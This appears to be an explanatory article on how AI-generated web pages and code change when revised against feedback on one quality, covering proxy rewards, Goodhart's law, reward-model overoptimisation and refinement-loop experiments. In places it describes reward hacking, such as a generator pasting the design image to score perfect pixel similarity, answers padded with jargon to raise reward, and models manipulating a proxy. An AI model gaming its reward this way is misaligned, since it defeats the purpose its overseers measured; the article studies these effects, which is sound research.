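# Trade-offs between quality dimensions when AI output is optimised against feedback on one of them

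## What the feedback sees and what it misses

After an AI model drafts a web page, program or design, a person or a second model often criticises the draft, and the first model revises it to improve it. This feedback may address only one aspect, such as how a page looks, but the revisions can change others too. Researchers have reported that a page can become harder to maintain as its looks improve, but also that it can become tidier.

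### Two pages with the same screenshot

Suppose two web pages for the same small shop produce identical screenshots in a browser window 1,280 pixels wide. Both show a header, a row of three product cards and blue buttons, but the pages' code differs. The first page has a flexible layout. Its cards share the window's width and wrap onto a new line when there isn't enough room, its boxes adjust their height to fit their text, and its blue is defined once, by name, in the stylesheet. The second page uses fixed coordinates. Each card sits a set number of pixels from the left and top edges, each box has a set height, and the value of the blue is repeated for every button, link and border.

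When the window narrows to 320 pixels, the cards on the flexible page drop into a single column. On the fixed page, the third card still begins some 860 pixels from the left, so the reader has to scroll sideways to find it. *Understanding SC 1.4.10 Reflow (Level AA)* explains an accessibility criterion from W3C, the consortium that publishes web standards. Content that scrolls vertically should work without sideways scrolling at a width of 320 CSS pixels, the unit in which web pages measure length. The criterion helps phone users, and also desktop readers with poor sight, because zooming a 1,280-pixel window to 400% leaves the same 320 pixels. An older draft, *Understanding Reflow*, recommends responsive design, a layout that adapts to the window, as the most effective remedy.

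If the reader enlarges only the text, flexible boxes grow and push the content below them down the page. A fixed box keeps its height, so the text spills over the content below or is cut off at the edge.

Then the shop changes its colours. The web.dev tutorial *Custom properties* describes a developer who has used one blue for button borders, link text and header backgrounds, and then receives a style guide with a different primary colour. If the blue is stored as a named value, the developer changes one line. Otherwise they have to find every copy, along with any lighter and darker variants, and anything they miss keeps the old colour.

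A critic that receives only the 1,280-pixel screenshot cannot tell these pages apart, because a browser renders both as the same picture at that width. Any score or comment based on that picture alone will be the same for both pages, apart from random variation in the critic's output, and a better vision model would not help. A second screenshot at 320 pixels would expose the fixed coordinates, but the repeated blue can be found only by reading the code or trying to change it.

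*Figma2Code* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in real generated code. The paper tests ways of turning files from Figma, a widely used design tool, into web code, and compares a header generated by the model Grok4 with a handwritten version. Grok4's code sets the header's position and height as literal pixel values (20 from the left, 56 from the top and 44 high). The handwritten code uses the styling framework's predefined lengths, which equal the same number of pixels at the default text size. It also uses a proper header tag, where Grok4 used a generic container.

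A more extreme case in their comparison of methods is a plugin that converts the design file using fixed templates. It had the lowest pixel error, 0.12 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, against 0.19 to 0.22 for the methods that used a language model. But its ratio of absolute positioning, the technique behind the fixed page above, was 58%, against 0.01% for direct prompting with the picture alone, and it used no relative units. Even its visual similarity to the design depended on the measure. On their other visual measure, which compares pages using an image-recognition model, the plugin scored 0.62, well below the best method's 0.80.

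In whole apps, too, better appearance can come with worse code. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app generation, compares models over 29 apps. Claude Opus 4.6 led on appearance, but it wrote 2.2 times as many lines as GPT-5, and 19.9% of its components were dead code, against 7.8% for GPT-5. The comparison is between models, and nobody had revised the apps to please a visual critic, so it shows that appearance is a poor guide to the state of the code but not that improving one harms the other.

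### The parts of a refinement loop

A refinement loop repeats criticism and revision. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (Sansford, Law and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for web pages that has all the usual parts. A generator, the model that produces the work, writes a first version from the user's request. A renderer, here an automated browser, turns the code into a picture. A critic gives the feedback that guides the revision, and this loop uses two. The first, a vision-language model, comments on the screenshot. The second, a language model, uses those comments and the code to write instructions for a programmer. Another call to a language model then rewrites the page. An evaluator scores the result, and selection keeps the highest-scoring version so far.

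For a request x and current code y, one round runs as follows:

- visual critique: v = V(x, R(y))
- combined critique: c = C(x, y, v)
- revised code: y′ = I(x, y, c)

The first line depends on the code only through the image the code produces. The next round starts from y′ even if y′ did not score better than its predecessor. Later rounds can therefore build on a clumsy revision that isn't selected at the end.

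A quality that the visual critic misses can still enter the loop elsewhere, as happened here. The visual critic was told to report responsive-design problems "visible at current viewport", meaning at the screenshot's window width. The second critic could read the code but was told to put the visual complaints ahead of faults in the code. The instructions for revision, however, were to make the page responsive and not to use arbitrary values, and code quality was one of the evaluator's four scores. Over the rounds, code quality fell for the weakest of the three generators that Sansford and colleagues tried and rose for the other two.

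Their evaluator averaged the four scores into a composite score, a single number formed by weighting and adding several. A composite lets gains on some dimensions offset losses on others. A revision that gains a point on each of three dimensions and loses two points on code quality raises the average by a quarter of a point, so selection keeps it. A gate is instead a condition, such as passing all tests, that a revision must meet regardless of how well it does elsewhere. Selection can also work without revision. In best-of-n sampling, the generator produces n independent versions and a ranker picks the one it scores highest.

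Feedback of this kind, given at the time of use, changes one page but not the model, so a user who dislikes the third version can go back to the first. When feedback serves as a reward in training, an automatic scorer rates many trial outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Habits the model acquires from this training can appear in later pages that nobody scores. ReLook, an earlier system that Sansford and colleagues describe, trains a web-coding model with such a reward, using a vision-language critic that judges rendered pages. Sansford and colleagues also tried an intermediate approach. They ran their loop on 1,200 training tasks, kept the best version of each page, and trained the weakest generator to write such pages in one go. With this approach, flaws the critic misses can affect the model only through the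 pages that were kept.

### Which qualities, and whose list

A quality dimension is one respect in which an output can be better or worse. For software, the international standard ISO/IEC 25010 defines a product quality model, whose current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) has nine characteristics, each with subcharacteristics. The nine are functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Studies of generated code mostly use plainer names, and the ones that matter most here correspond roughly as follows.

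| Common name | Nearest place in ISO/IEC 25010 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Functional suitability | The product gives accurate results and does what its users need |
| Speed | Performance efficiency | It responds in the required time and stays within its resources |
| Security | Security | Its data stay confidential and intact, and it withstands attack |
| Maintainability | Maintainability | Its maintainers can modify it effectively and efficiently |
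| Responsive layout | Flexibility (adaptability) | It adapts to other devices and conditions of use |
| Appearance | Interaction capability (user engagement) | It presents its functions in an inviting way |

Appearance fits the standard least well. The 2023 edition replaced the 2011 subcharacteristic "user interface aesthetics" with user engagement, which is about encouraging people to keep using the product. Visual fidelity, how closely the rendered result matches a requested or reference appearance, has no separate entry. Illustrations and posters fall outside a standard for information technology, and studies of them use their own criteria.

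A draft companion standard on measurement, from ISO/IEC (2026), separates inherent measures, which an evaluator can take from source code without running it, from behavioural measures, which need the running product. For example, the share of literal values in a stylesheet is inherent, while whether the third card is reachable at 320 pixels is behavioural. For maintainability, the draft highly recommends comparing the time a modification took with the time it was expected to take, which requires someone to make the modification. Its proposed check on cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a piece of code, gets the lowest of three recommendation levels, which is for measures of unknown reliability. The only measure for user engagement has the same rating. Comparisons of attractive pages with tidy code often use these kinds of measure. The draft may change before publication.

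Researchers and practitioners also prioritise different quality dimensions. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 109 papers on qualities of generated code beyond functional correctness and mapped them to the ISO/IEC model. Security accounted for 33.6%, performance efficiency for 23.3% and maintainability for 17.2%. Practitioners in two industry workshops, a small sample, put maintainability and readability first. They warned that generated code could make technical debt, the future work that hasty code creates, accumulate faster. If nobody scores a dimension, losses on it will not appear in the results.

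### Proxies and side effects

No instrument reads off whether a page is good. A loop or a training run optimises a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the full quality people want. Gui and colleagues write the full goal for their task as a formula: find the code C that maximises

−α·D + β·RS(C) + γ·MS(C)

where D is the visible difference from the design, RS a score for responsive layout and MS a score for maintainability. The weights α, β and γ are zero or positive. Feedback on appearance alone amounts to setting β and γ to zero. Appearance is then the target dimension, the one that the feedback or reward addresses, while responsive layout and maintainability are untargeted: they matter, but the feedback leaves them out.

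With those weights at zero, the fixed page scores the same as the flexible one, so the proxy alone creates no incentive to produce it. For maintainability to fall, something else has to favour the fixed page. Literal coordinates may be an easier way to match the pixels, or the generator may patch old code that it should have rebuilt. Formal models of incentives give conditions under which such a pressure arises.

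A side effect is any change in an untargeted dimension that comes from optimising the target, and it can be welcome. For example, a visual critic might report that the buttons use four slightly different blues. If the generator fixes this by defining one named blue and using it throughout, the code also becomes easier to change, even though the feedback was only about appearance.

Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a generator rewarded for pixel similarity to a design could write code that displays the design image across the whole window. The score would be perfect, but the page would have no selectable text or working buttons. The fixed page is a milder case. It looks as requested and its buttons work, so the target dimension has really improved, but other dimensions have got worse. The distinction between the two cases is not sharp,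 because it depends on how much of the purpose one counts.

### Real trade-offs, avoidable damage and faulty measures

Suppose that over three rounds a page's appearance score rises and its maintainability score falls. A trade-off between the two is one of three possible explanations.

A trade-off is real when no available output combines the new appearance with the old maintainability. If the user wants an animated header, for example, someone has to maintain the code for the animation. Outputs that can't be improved on one dimension without loss on another form the Pareto frontier, so a feedback loop that moves along the frontier improves one dimension and worsens another.

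The damage may instead have been avoidable. A loop that ends with the fixed shop page has lost maintainability without improving the screenshot, because the flexible page would have looked the same. But the loss was avoidable only if the flexible page was available to the generator. A strong generator may write that page on request, while a weak one may never reach it in the rounds it has. The same fall in the score can therefore be avoidable for one generator and a real trade-off for another, given what each can produce.

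A score can also worsen when the output has not, because the measure is flawed. The ratio of absolute positioning in *Figma2Code* counts elements that the code takes out of the page's normal flow. Adding a menu that stays pinned to the top of the window raises the ratio, even though this is a proper use of the technique. Line counts have a similar weakness, because a longer app may be bloated or may do more. The share of dead components in *Looks Right, Works Right* is better evidence of bloat, since unused code does nothing for the user. Measures can also miss real problems. A count of tags would give a good score to a page with tidy tags and tangled scripts.

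The three explanations call for different evidence. Showing that the damage was avoidable takes only one counterexample, a page the generator could have produced that looks as good and is easier to maintain. Proving a real trade-off would require ruling out every page the generator could have produced. No experiment can do that directly, but a long search without a counterexample makes a trade-off more likely. To test whether the measure is at fault, the evaluator needs a held-out measure, one that played no part in producing or selecting the pages. The most direct is the time programmers take to make the same change to each version.

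## Formal models of rewarding one dimension among several

Feedback on appearance can lower maintainability only if something links the two. Economists studied such links in pay contracts long before anyone trained a language model on a reward. They asked what a worker neglects when the employer pays for only part of the job.

### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over teachers' pay. Supporters of bonuses for pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected teachers to give up teaching whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and preferred a fixed salary.

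In the model, a principal pays and an agent works. The agent, here a teacher, puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking. The principal benefits from both but can observe only a noisy measure of the effort on basic skills. The wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each measured unit. Effort also has a personal cost to the teacher, C(t₁, t₂), which gets steeper as effort grows. Apart from the fixed sum and an allowance for risk, neither of which affects the choice, the teacher picks the efforts that maximise

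α·t₁ − C(t₁, t₂)

Teachers enjoy the work up to a point, so they put some effort into higher-order thinking even without a bonus for it.

Raising α increases t₁. Its effect on t₂ depends on C₁₂, the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes and t₂ falls, as when test drill leaves the teacher with less energy for discussion. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements and t₂ rises, as when preparing the drill makes the discussion easier to prepare.

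An invented cost function shows the difference in numbers:

C = ½(t₁ − 1)² + ½(t₂ − 1)² + k(t₁ − 1)(t₂ − 1)

Here C₁₂ equals k. Without a bonus, the teacher puts one unit of effort into each task. A bonus of 0.75 raises t₁ to 2 whether k is ½ or −½. But t₂ falls to 0.5 when k is ½, and rises to 1.5 when k is −½.

Holmstrom and Milgrom then derive the bonus that is best for principal and agent together:

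α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the principal values a little more effort on each task, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task's marginal cost rises, r is the agent's risk aversion, and σ² is the noise in the measure. The numerator is the value of the extra drill minus the value of the discussion it displaces. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy, because the noise makes the teacher's income uncertain.

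Suppose that noise doesn't matter in the invented example. With k = ½ and two equally valuable tasks, the best bonus is half of what it would be if the tasks were independent. If higher-order thinking is worth twice as much as basic skills, the best bonus is zero, and if it is worth more than that, the best bonus is negative. With k = −½ and equally valuable tasks, the best bonus is one and a half times the independent level, because it also encourages the unmeasured task.

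In the paper's second example, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's care, courtesy or advice. The contractor finds an hour on either task equally burdensome, so even a tiny bonus for punctuality leads them to put all their effort into finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without any care is worth nothing, so the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. When the two kinds of effort are imperfect substitutes, the formula above can still favour a small bonus.

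A generator earns no wage and doesn't get tired, so the multitask model applies to it only by analogy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the model to AI alignment and argues that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent there. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) likens linked costs between tasks to constraints on the combinations of qualities that an AI system can produce. In a refinement loop, the scarce resource might be the number of rounds, the length of the output, or the number of instructions that one revision can follow. Experiments would have to determine the sign of C₁₂ for appearance and maintainability.

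### Leaving attributes out of the goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the state of the world as L numbers, without wages or effort. Each number measures an attribute that a person values, such as the quality of a service or its variety, and the person's utility U rises with every attribute. A state s is possible only if G(s) ≤ 0. G also rises with every attribute, so increasing one leaves less room to increase the others. Each attribute has a minimum value.

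Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model any AI agent as a robot that changes the state step by step to raise a proxy utility, which counts only some of the attributes. They assume that the robot eventually raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows. They first prove that, if the state settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could increase the proxy further by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

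An attribute at its floor may do little harm, so the main theorem adds conditions. Choose any level of utility, however low. Optimising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to that level or below it if

- moving far enough in any direction makes the state either impossible or undesirable, and
- at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Formally, the paper's requirement about moving far is that, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Diminishing returns help to meet this requirement. As an attribute grows, each further unit must add less and less utility for the resources it uses.

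Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that ranks posts for users. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content, and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the system maximises a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, those two rise to about 7.07 each, the other two fall to zero, and utility is about 14.1. In the simulation, which started with high variety and well-being, utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell. It ended below its starting value for every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

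The result depends on several assumptions that a refinement loop may not meet. It concerns the end of a long optimisation, and three rounds of criticism may stop well short of that. The harm also depends on how bad the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is. A page that nobody will edit again loses little when its maintainability falls. By contrast, training on one quality can lead to trivial programs, which are close to the minimum for usefulness. The theorem also requires a fixed proxy and omitted attributes that are free to fall. If the robot must keep those attributes at their starting values, and the proxy matches the person's utility function on the remaining attributes, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility.

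The argument assumes that G rises with every attribute, so that lowering maintainability always lets the robot improve appearance. It fails when tidy code makes a consistent appearance easier to achieve, because lowering maintainability then frees nothing to use on appearance. This case corresponds to complementary tasks in the teacher model.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also distinguish a worst-case robot from an efficient one. The worst-case robot can greatly reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one, so the only plan that guarantees the person no loss is to switch it off at once. An efficient robot lowers omitted attributes only as much as gains in the proxy require. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps by an efficient robot raise the person's utility if the proxy counts the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. As the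 state changes, the person has to update which attributes the proxy counts.

### Harm begins where slack ends

A small example shows when the loss begins. Let v be the visual fidelity of a page and m its maintainability, where neither can be negative and their sum can't exceed 10. Overall quality is √v + √m, so each extra point on a dimension adds less than the one before. Suppose that the first draft has v = m = 2 and that the critic's feedback is aimed only at increasing v.

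| State of the page | v | m | Unused room | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.83 |
| All room used | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.24 |
| One point further | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Appearance at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Best split | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |

The first draft left room to raise v from 2 to 8 without lowering m, and doing so raises quality by half. Beyond 8, each point added to v lowers m by one point. Quality falls by 0.24 with the first such point and by 0.84 with the second, but a critic who looks only at v would report steady progress up to 10.

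An evaluator who compared only the first and last drafts would also report progress, since quality rose from 2.83 to 3.16. An intermediate draft was better than both, but only scores from every round would show it. Quality never falls below its starting value because m can't go below zero, so the theorem's condition that the floor be low enough doesn't hold for that value.

Maintainability starts to fall once the slack runs out, but overall quality can keep rising. If the first draft had v = 2 and m = 7, the slack would run out at v = 3, with a quality of 4.38. Trading two points of m for two more of v would then raise quality to its maximum of 4.47, at v = 5, and further trades would lower it.

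A gate that kept m at 2 or above would stop the original loop at v = 8 and m = 2, where quality is 4.24. From there, another point of m adds more quality than another point of v, so to reach 4.47 the critic's feedback must switch to maintainability until v and m are equal.

### When a proxy ranks two options the wrong way round

The loop above goes wrong because the proxy gives a higher score to the page with v = 10 than to the page with v = 8, though the second is better overall. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build their definition on such reversals. They work with policies, rules that determine how an agent acts, and write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

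J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, a result that scores higher is never worse for the owner, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room that the proxy counts. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Leaving details out is safe as long as the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that the proxy includes. By that standard, a visual score for web pages is unsafe whenever a small gain in appearance can come with a large loss in maintainability.

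Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If policies are plotted by these frequencies, those with equal reward lie on a straight line or flat surface. When the surfaces for the proxy and the true reward run in different directions, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

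For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. This is somewhat reassuring for best-of-n sampling, where a ranker orders only a few finished drafts. The definition is also stricter than the everyday meaning of reward hacking. A proxy counts as hackable if switching between any two policies in the set would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, and Skalse and colleagues warn that an optimiser may never come across such a switch.

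*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The two definitions can classify the page in the table differently. Leaving the correlation requirement aside, a loop that starts at a quality of 2.83 and ends at 3.16 isn't hacking relative to the first draft, even though the proxy ranked two of the loop's pages in the wrong order. The same loop is hacking if the baseline is the page at 4.24.

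### Curves that rise and then fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how soon the harm appears, which definitions of this kind don't specify, in models of the GPT-3 generation. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores for those answers.

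The gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimisation. To measure the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised and the original model. The divergence is a statistical measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. Two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

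- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and vary with the proxy. In the formula for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labelled pairs gave better gold scores. A larger language model started from a higher gold score but overoptimised by about the same amount.

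The finding is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues discuss four variants of the law from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy is the true score plus random error, selecting for high proxy scores also selects for positive errors. When the true score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, the true score rises on average by half as much as the proxy. Noise of this kind makes the improvement smaller but does not reverse it.

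*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range where the proxy was accurate. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths, but not at ten times the usual length. Gao and colleagues think this variant causes most of the fall in their curves, and compare it to the omitted attributes of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

*Causal* Goodhart is a confusion of correlation with cause. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

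In *adversarial* Goodhart, the model actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones.

The gold model gave one overall score, so the curves don't show which quality dimension got worse. Like any learned judge, it also misses some flaws.

Later work has extended the curves to other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived and tested a limit on the best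 achievable gain, which grows roughly like

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K the divergence that the optimiser may use. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't add to this limit without more comparisons. More comparisons help only slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 of them, the range in the experiments, multiplies √log M by about 1.4. The curve fitted the peak scores closely, but for the smallest proxy a plain log M did almost as well.

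A detailed checklist can fail in the same way as a learned reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and gave them a separate "gold" score on unfamiliar questions. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. In a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

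The initial rise isn't guaranteed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while the number of correct answers on 84 held-out examples fell from 42 to 28. By the end of training, the answers were 86 words longer and had more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 examples, 141 answers went from right to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to right.

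A flawed proxy can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score, so that every value is wrong but the ranking is still perfect. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true score can improve throughout optimisation, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the proxy's accuracy among the best outputs determines the result. A visual critic that reliably separates broken pages from decent ones may therefore still be unreliable for choosing between two polished ones.

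### Four ways one dimension can move another

The four types of link between dimensions described below are an interpretation that draws on these papers' models. This classification does not appear in any of the papers, and its predictions still need testing.

When appearance and maintainability share a limit, maintainability should hold steady until the limit is reached and then fall with each further gain in appearance. More rounds, a longer permitted output or a more capable generator should delay the fall because they raise that limit. Putting some weight on maintainability should recover part of the loss but make appearance noticeably worse.

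Unguarded damage can occur even when the quality dimensions do not compete. A generator that rewrites a whole page to move one button may also drop a label, break a script or duplicate a rule that it should have reused, and nobody checks for these errors. Such losses should grow with the number and size of the edits, even in rounds where the appearance score stays the same. An instruction to revise the page, without any visual criticism, should cause similar losses. A gate such as a set of tests should prevent the damage it can detect while barely affecting appearance, because the damage did not improve appearance. The robot that destroys resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst case does this kind of damage.

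Sometimes the requirements themselves conflict. If a client insists on pale grey text on a white background, people with poor sight will find it hard to read, however good the generator is. Readability should then drop in the first revision that meets the request, and further rounds won't restore it. A gate on readability would reject the colour the client wants. The loss should appear only in tasks that contain such a request, so an evaluator can look for it by splitting the results by task.

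Fixing one fault can improve both dimensions. The four slightly different blues on the shop page make it look untidy and its code repetitive, and defining a single blue fixes both problems. As such faults are repaired, appearance and maintainability should rise together, most of all on pages that had many of them, and the joint gain should stop once the faults are gone. A correlation among first drafts is weak evidence of a shared cause because, as in causal Goodhart, a capable generator may write pages that are both attractive and tidy even if making a page more attractive does nothing for its code. Repairing the suspected fault and measuring both dimensions again is a better test.

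Several of these links can act in the same loop. Early rounds may repair shared faults and later ones run into a limit, so that maintainability rises and then falls. The mix of links can also differ between generators, since a weak one may have less room and make more careless edits than a strong one. An average over many pages can hide these differences. If maintainability rises by two points on half the pages and falls by two on the other half, the mean change is zero.

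## Experiments with a visual critic in web page generation

The loop that Sansford and colleagues published in April 2026 gives the most direct evidence on what visual criticism does to code, because a judge scored the code separately after every round. The requests came from WebDev Arena, where people ask for a web page and vote between two models' attempts. The researchers narrowed these to about 4,400 English requests for websites or web applications, drew 2,000 at random and reserved 600 for testing. For each test request, the loop produced a first draft and three revisions.

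### The critics and the judge

The generator was Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from Anthropic, or DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (Distill-Qwen-14B for short), an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. Distill-Qwen-14B was by far the weakest of the three. Sonnet 4.5 was always the visual critic, but the critic that read the code was the same model as the generator. Distill-Qwen-14B therefore had to turn Sonnet's comments into programming advice and then follow that advice itself.

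The decisive instruction in the code critic's prompt was "Prioritize issues identified in the visual feedback over code quality issues". The critic also had to include every visual complaint as a top priority, and to check for missing libraries only where their absence would spoil the page's appearance. The generator then had to address everything in the critique and return a complete new page.

The judge, a model that the paper does not name, scored each version from 1 to 10 in two separate calls. In one, it received the request and the screenshot, and scored how well the page did its task and how attractive it was. In the other, it received the request and the code, and scored how well the code did the task and how good the code was. Because the second call never included the screenshot, a page could not get a better code score just by looking good. The definition of code quality covered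 clarity, structure, functionality and modern design principles, so a lower score could mean that a page had become harder to maintain or that a button had stopped working.

### Code quality fell for one generator and rose for two

| Generator | Version | Task (visual) | Aesthetics | Task (code) | Code quality | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-14B | First draft | 5.618 | 6.158 | 4.244 | 4.923 | 5.236 |
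| | Round 3 | 6.561 | 6.801 | 4.635 | 4.764 | 5.690 |
| | Best version | 7.094 | 7.269 | 4.998 | 5.300 | 6.165 |
| Haiku 4.5 | First draft | 7.804 | 7.758 | 7.110 | 7.071 | 7.436 |
| | Round 3 | 8.135 | 7.970 | 7.782 | 7.560 | 7.862 |
| | Best version | 8.522 | 8.330 | 7.995 | 7.794 | 8.160 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | First draft | 8.106 | 7.690 | 7.346 | 7.192 | 7.584 |
| | Round 3 | 8.288 | 8.121 | 8.129 | 7.654 | 8.048 |
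| | Best version | 8.704 | 8.493 | 8.427 | 7.982 | 8.402 |

After three rounds, the weakest generator's pages scored 16.8% higher on their visual task but 3.2% lower on code quality. The composite score still rose by 8.7%, so it did not reveal the loss, which took only 0.04 points off a gain that would otherwise have been 0.49. Code quality rose by 6.9% for Haiku 4.5 and by 6.4% for Sonnet 4.5. For both, each of the two code scores gained more points than either visual score, although the visual critic never saw the code.

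The weakest generator's code quality fell in every round, from 4.923 to 4.840, 4.785 and 4.764. These are weaker evidence than three independent falls would be, because each version revised the one before and carried its faults forward. The composite means for this generator have an uncertainty of about ±0.05, but the scores for single dimensions are reported without one, so telling whether the total fall of 0.16 is more than chance would require a test on the page-by-page changes. Sonnet's code quality also fell in the third round, from 7.683 to 7.654, after rising in the first two, but this fall is too small to establish that a longer loop would have eroded the gain.

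Sansford and colleagues checked the judge against the votes of WebDev Arena users, who were choosing between pages and had no particular reason to consider how easy the code would be for someone else to edit. They did not compare the code scores with the opinions of working developers.

### Why the generators diverged

Sansford and colleagues attribute the loss of code quality in the weak generator, Distill-Qwen-14B, to the design of the loop. The code critic assessed the implementation mainly through the visual feedback, so refinement prioritised what users see over clean code. But the other two generators' code improved under the same prompts, so this priority could have done harm only in combination with something specific to the weak generator.

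One possible explanation is the code critic itself. Haiku and Sonnet may have added duplicated rules or broken scripts to the list of problems while translating the visual comments, whereas the 14-billion-parameter model may have passed on little beyond the visual complaints. Sansford and colleagues sorted 7,300 critiques into eight categories, one of which covered code quality and accessibility, and found that most concerned appearance and functionality. They did not break the categories down by generator, which would have been a simple check on this explanation. A stronger check would pair the weak generator with Sonnet as its code critic. If code quality then rose, the generator had lacked advice about the code, but if it still fell, the generator was probably making the edits badly.

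Page growth is a less likely cause of the decline in code quality. Visual critics often ask for missing sections and extra polish, and longer pages are harder to keep tidy. Token counts roughly indicate page length, since every round involves reading and rewriting the page. Between the first and third rounds, the tokens used per round grew by about 28% for Distill-Qwen-14B but by 64% for Sonnet 4.5. Some of that increase may come from longer critiques. Still, if page growth alone lowered code quality, Sonnet's code should have declined more than Distill-Qwen's.

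Careless rewriting might also cause the damage, regardless of what is in the critique. Sansford and colleagues had the weak generator improve its first draft without a critic, and code quality barely changed, from 4.923 to 4.942, while the composite rose by 1.5%. Asking for a rewrite therefore did not by itself harm the code. However, the comparison is imperfect because the prompt without a critic asked for better code quality as well as better layout and styling. The model also seems to have changed little in the rewrite, which gave it few chances to break anything.

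No version of the loop had a critic for code quality, so it is unclear how much of the loss was avoidable. If the weak generator could write better code when prompted to, such a critic should restore the code quality with almost no harm to the page's appearance. If the generator could follow only a limited number of instructions in one revision, each comment about the code would displace one about appearance, and the visual gains would shrink.

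### What choosing the best round does to the scores

The rows for the best version show better results. For the weakest generator, the 3.2% loss in code quality becomes a 7.6% gain, and the score of 5.300 is higher than the average for any single round, including the first draft.

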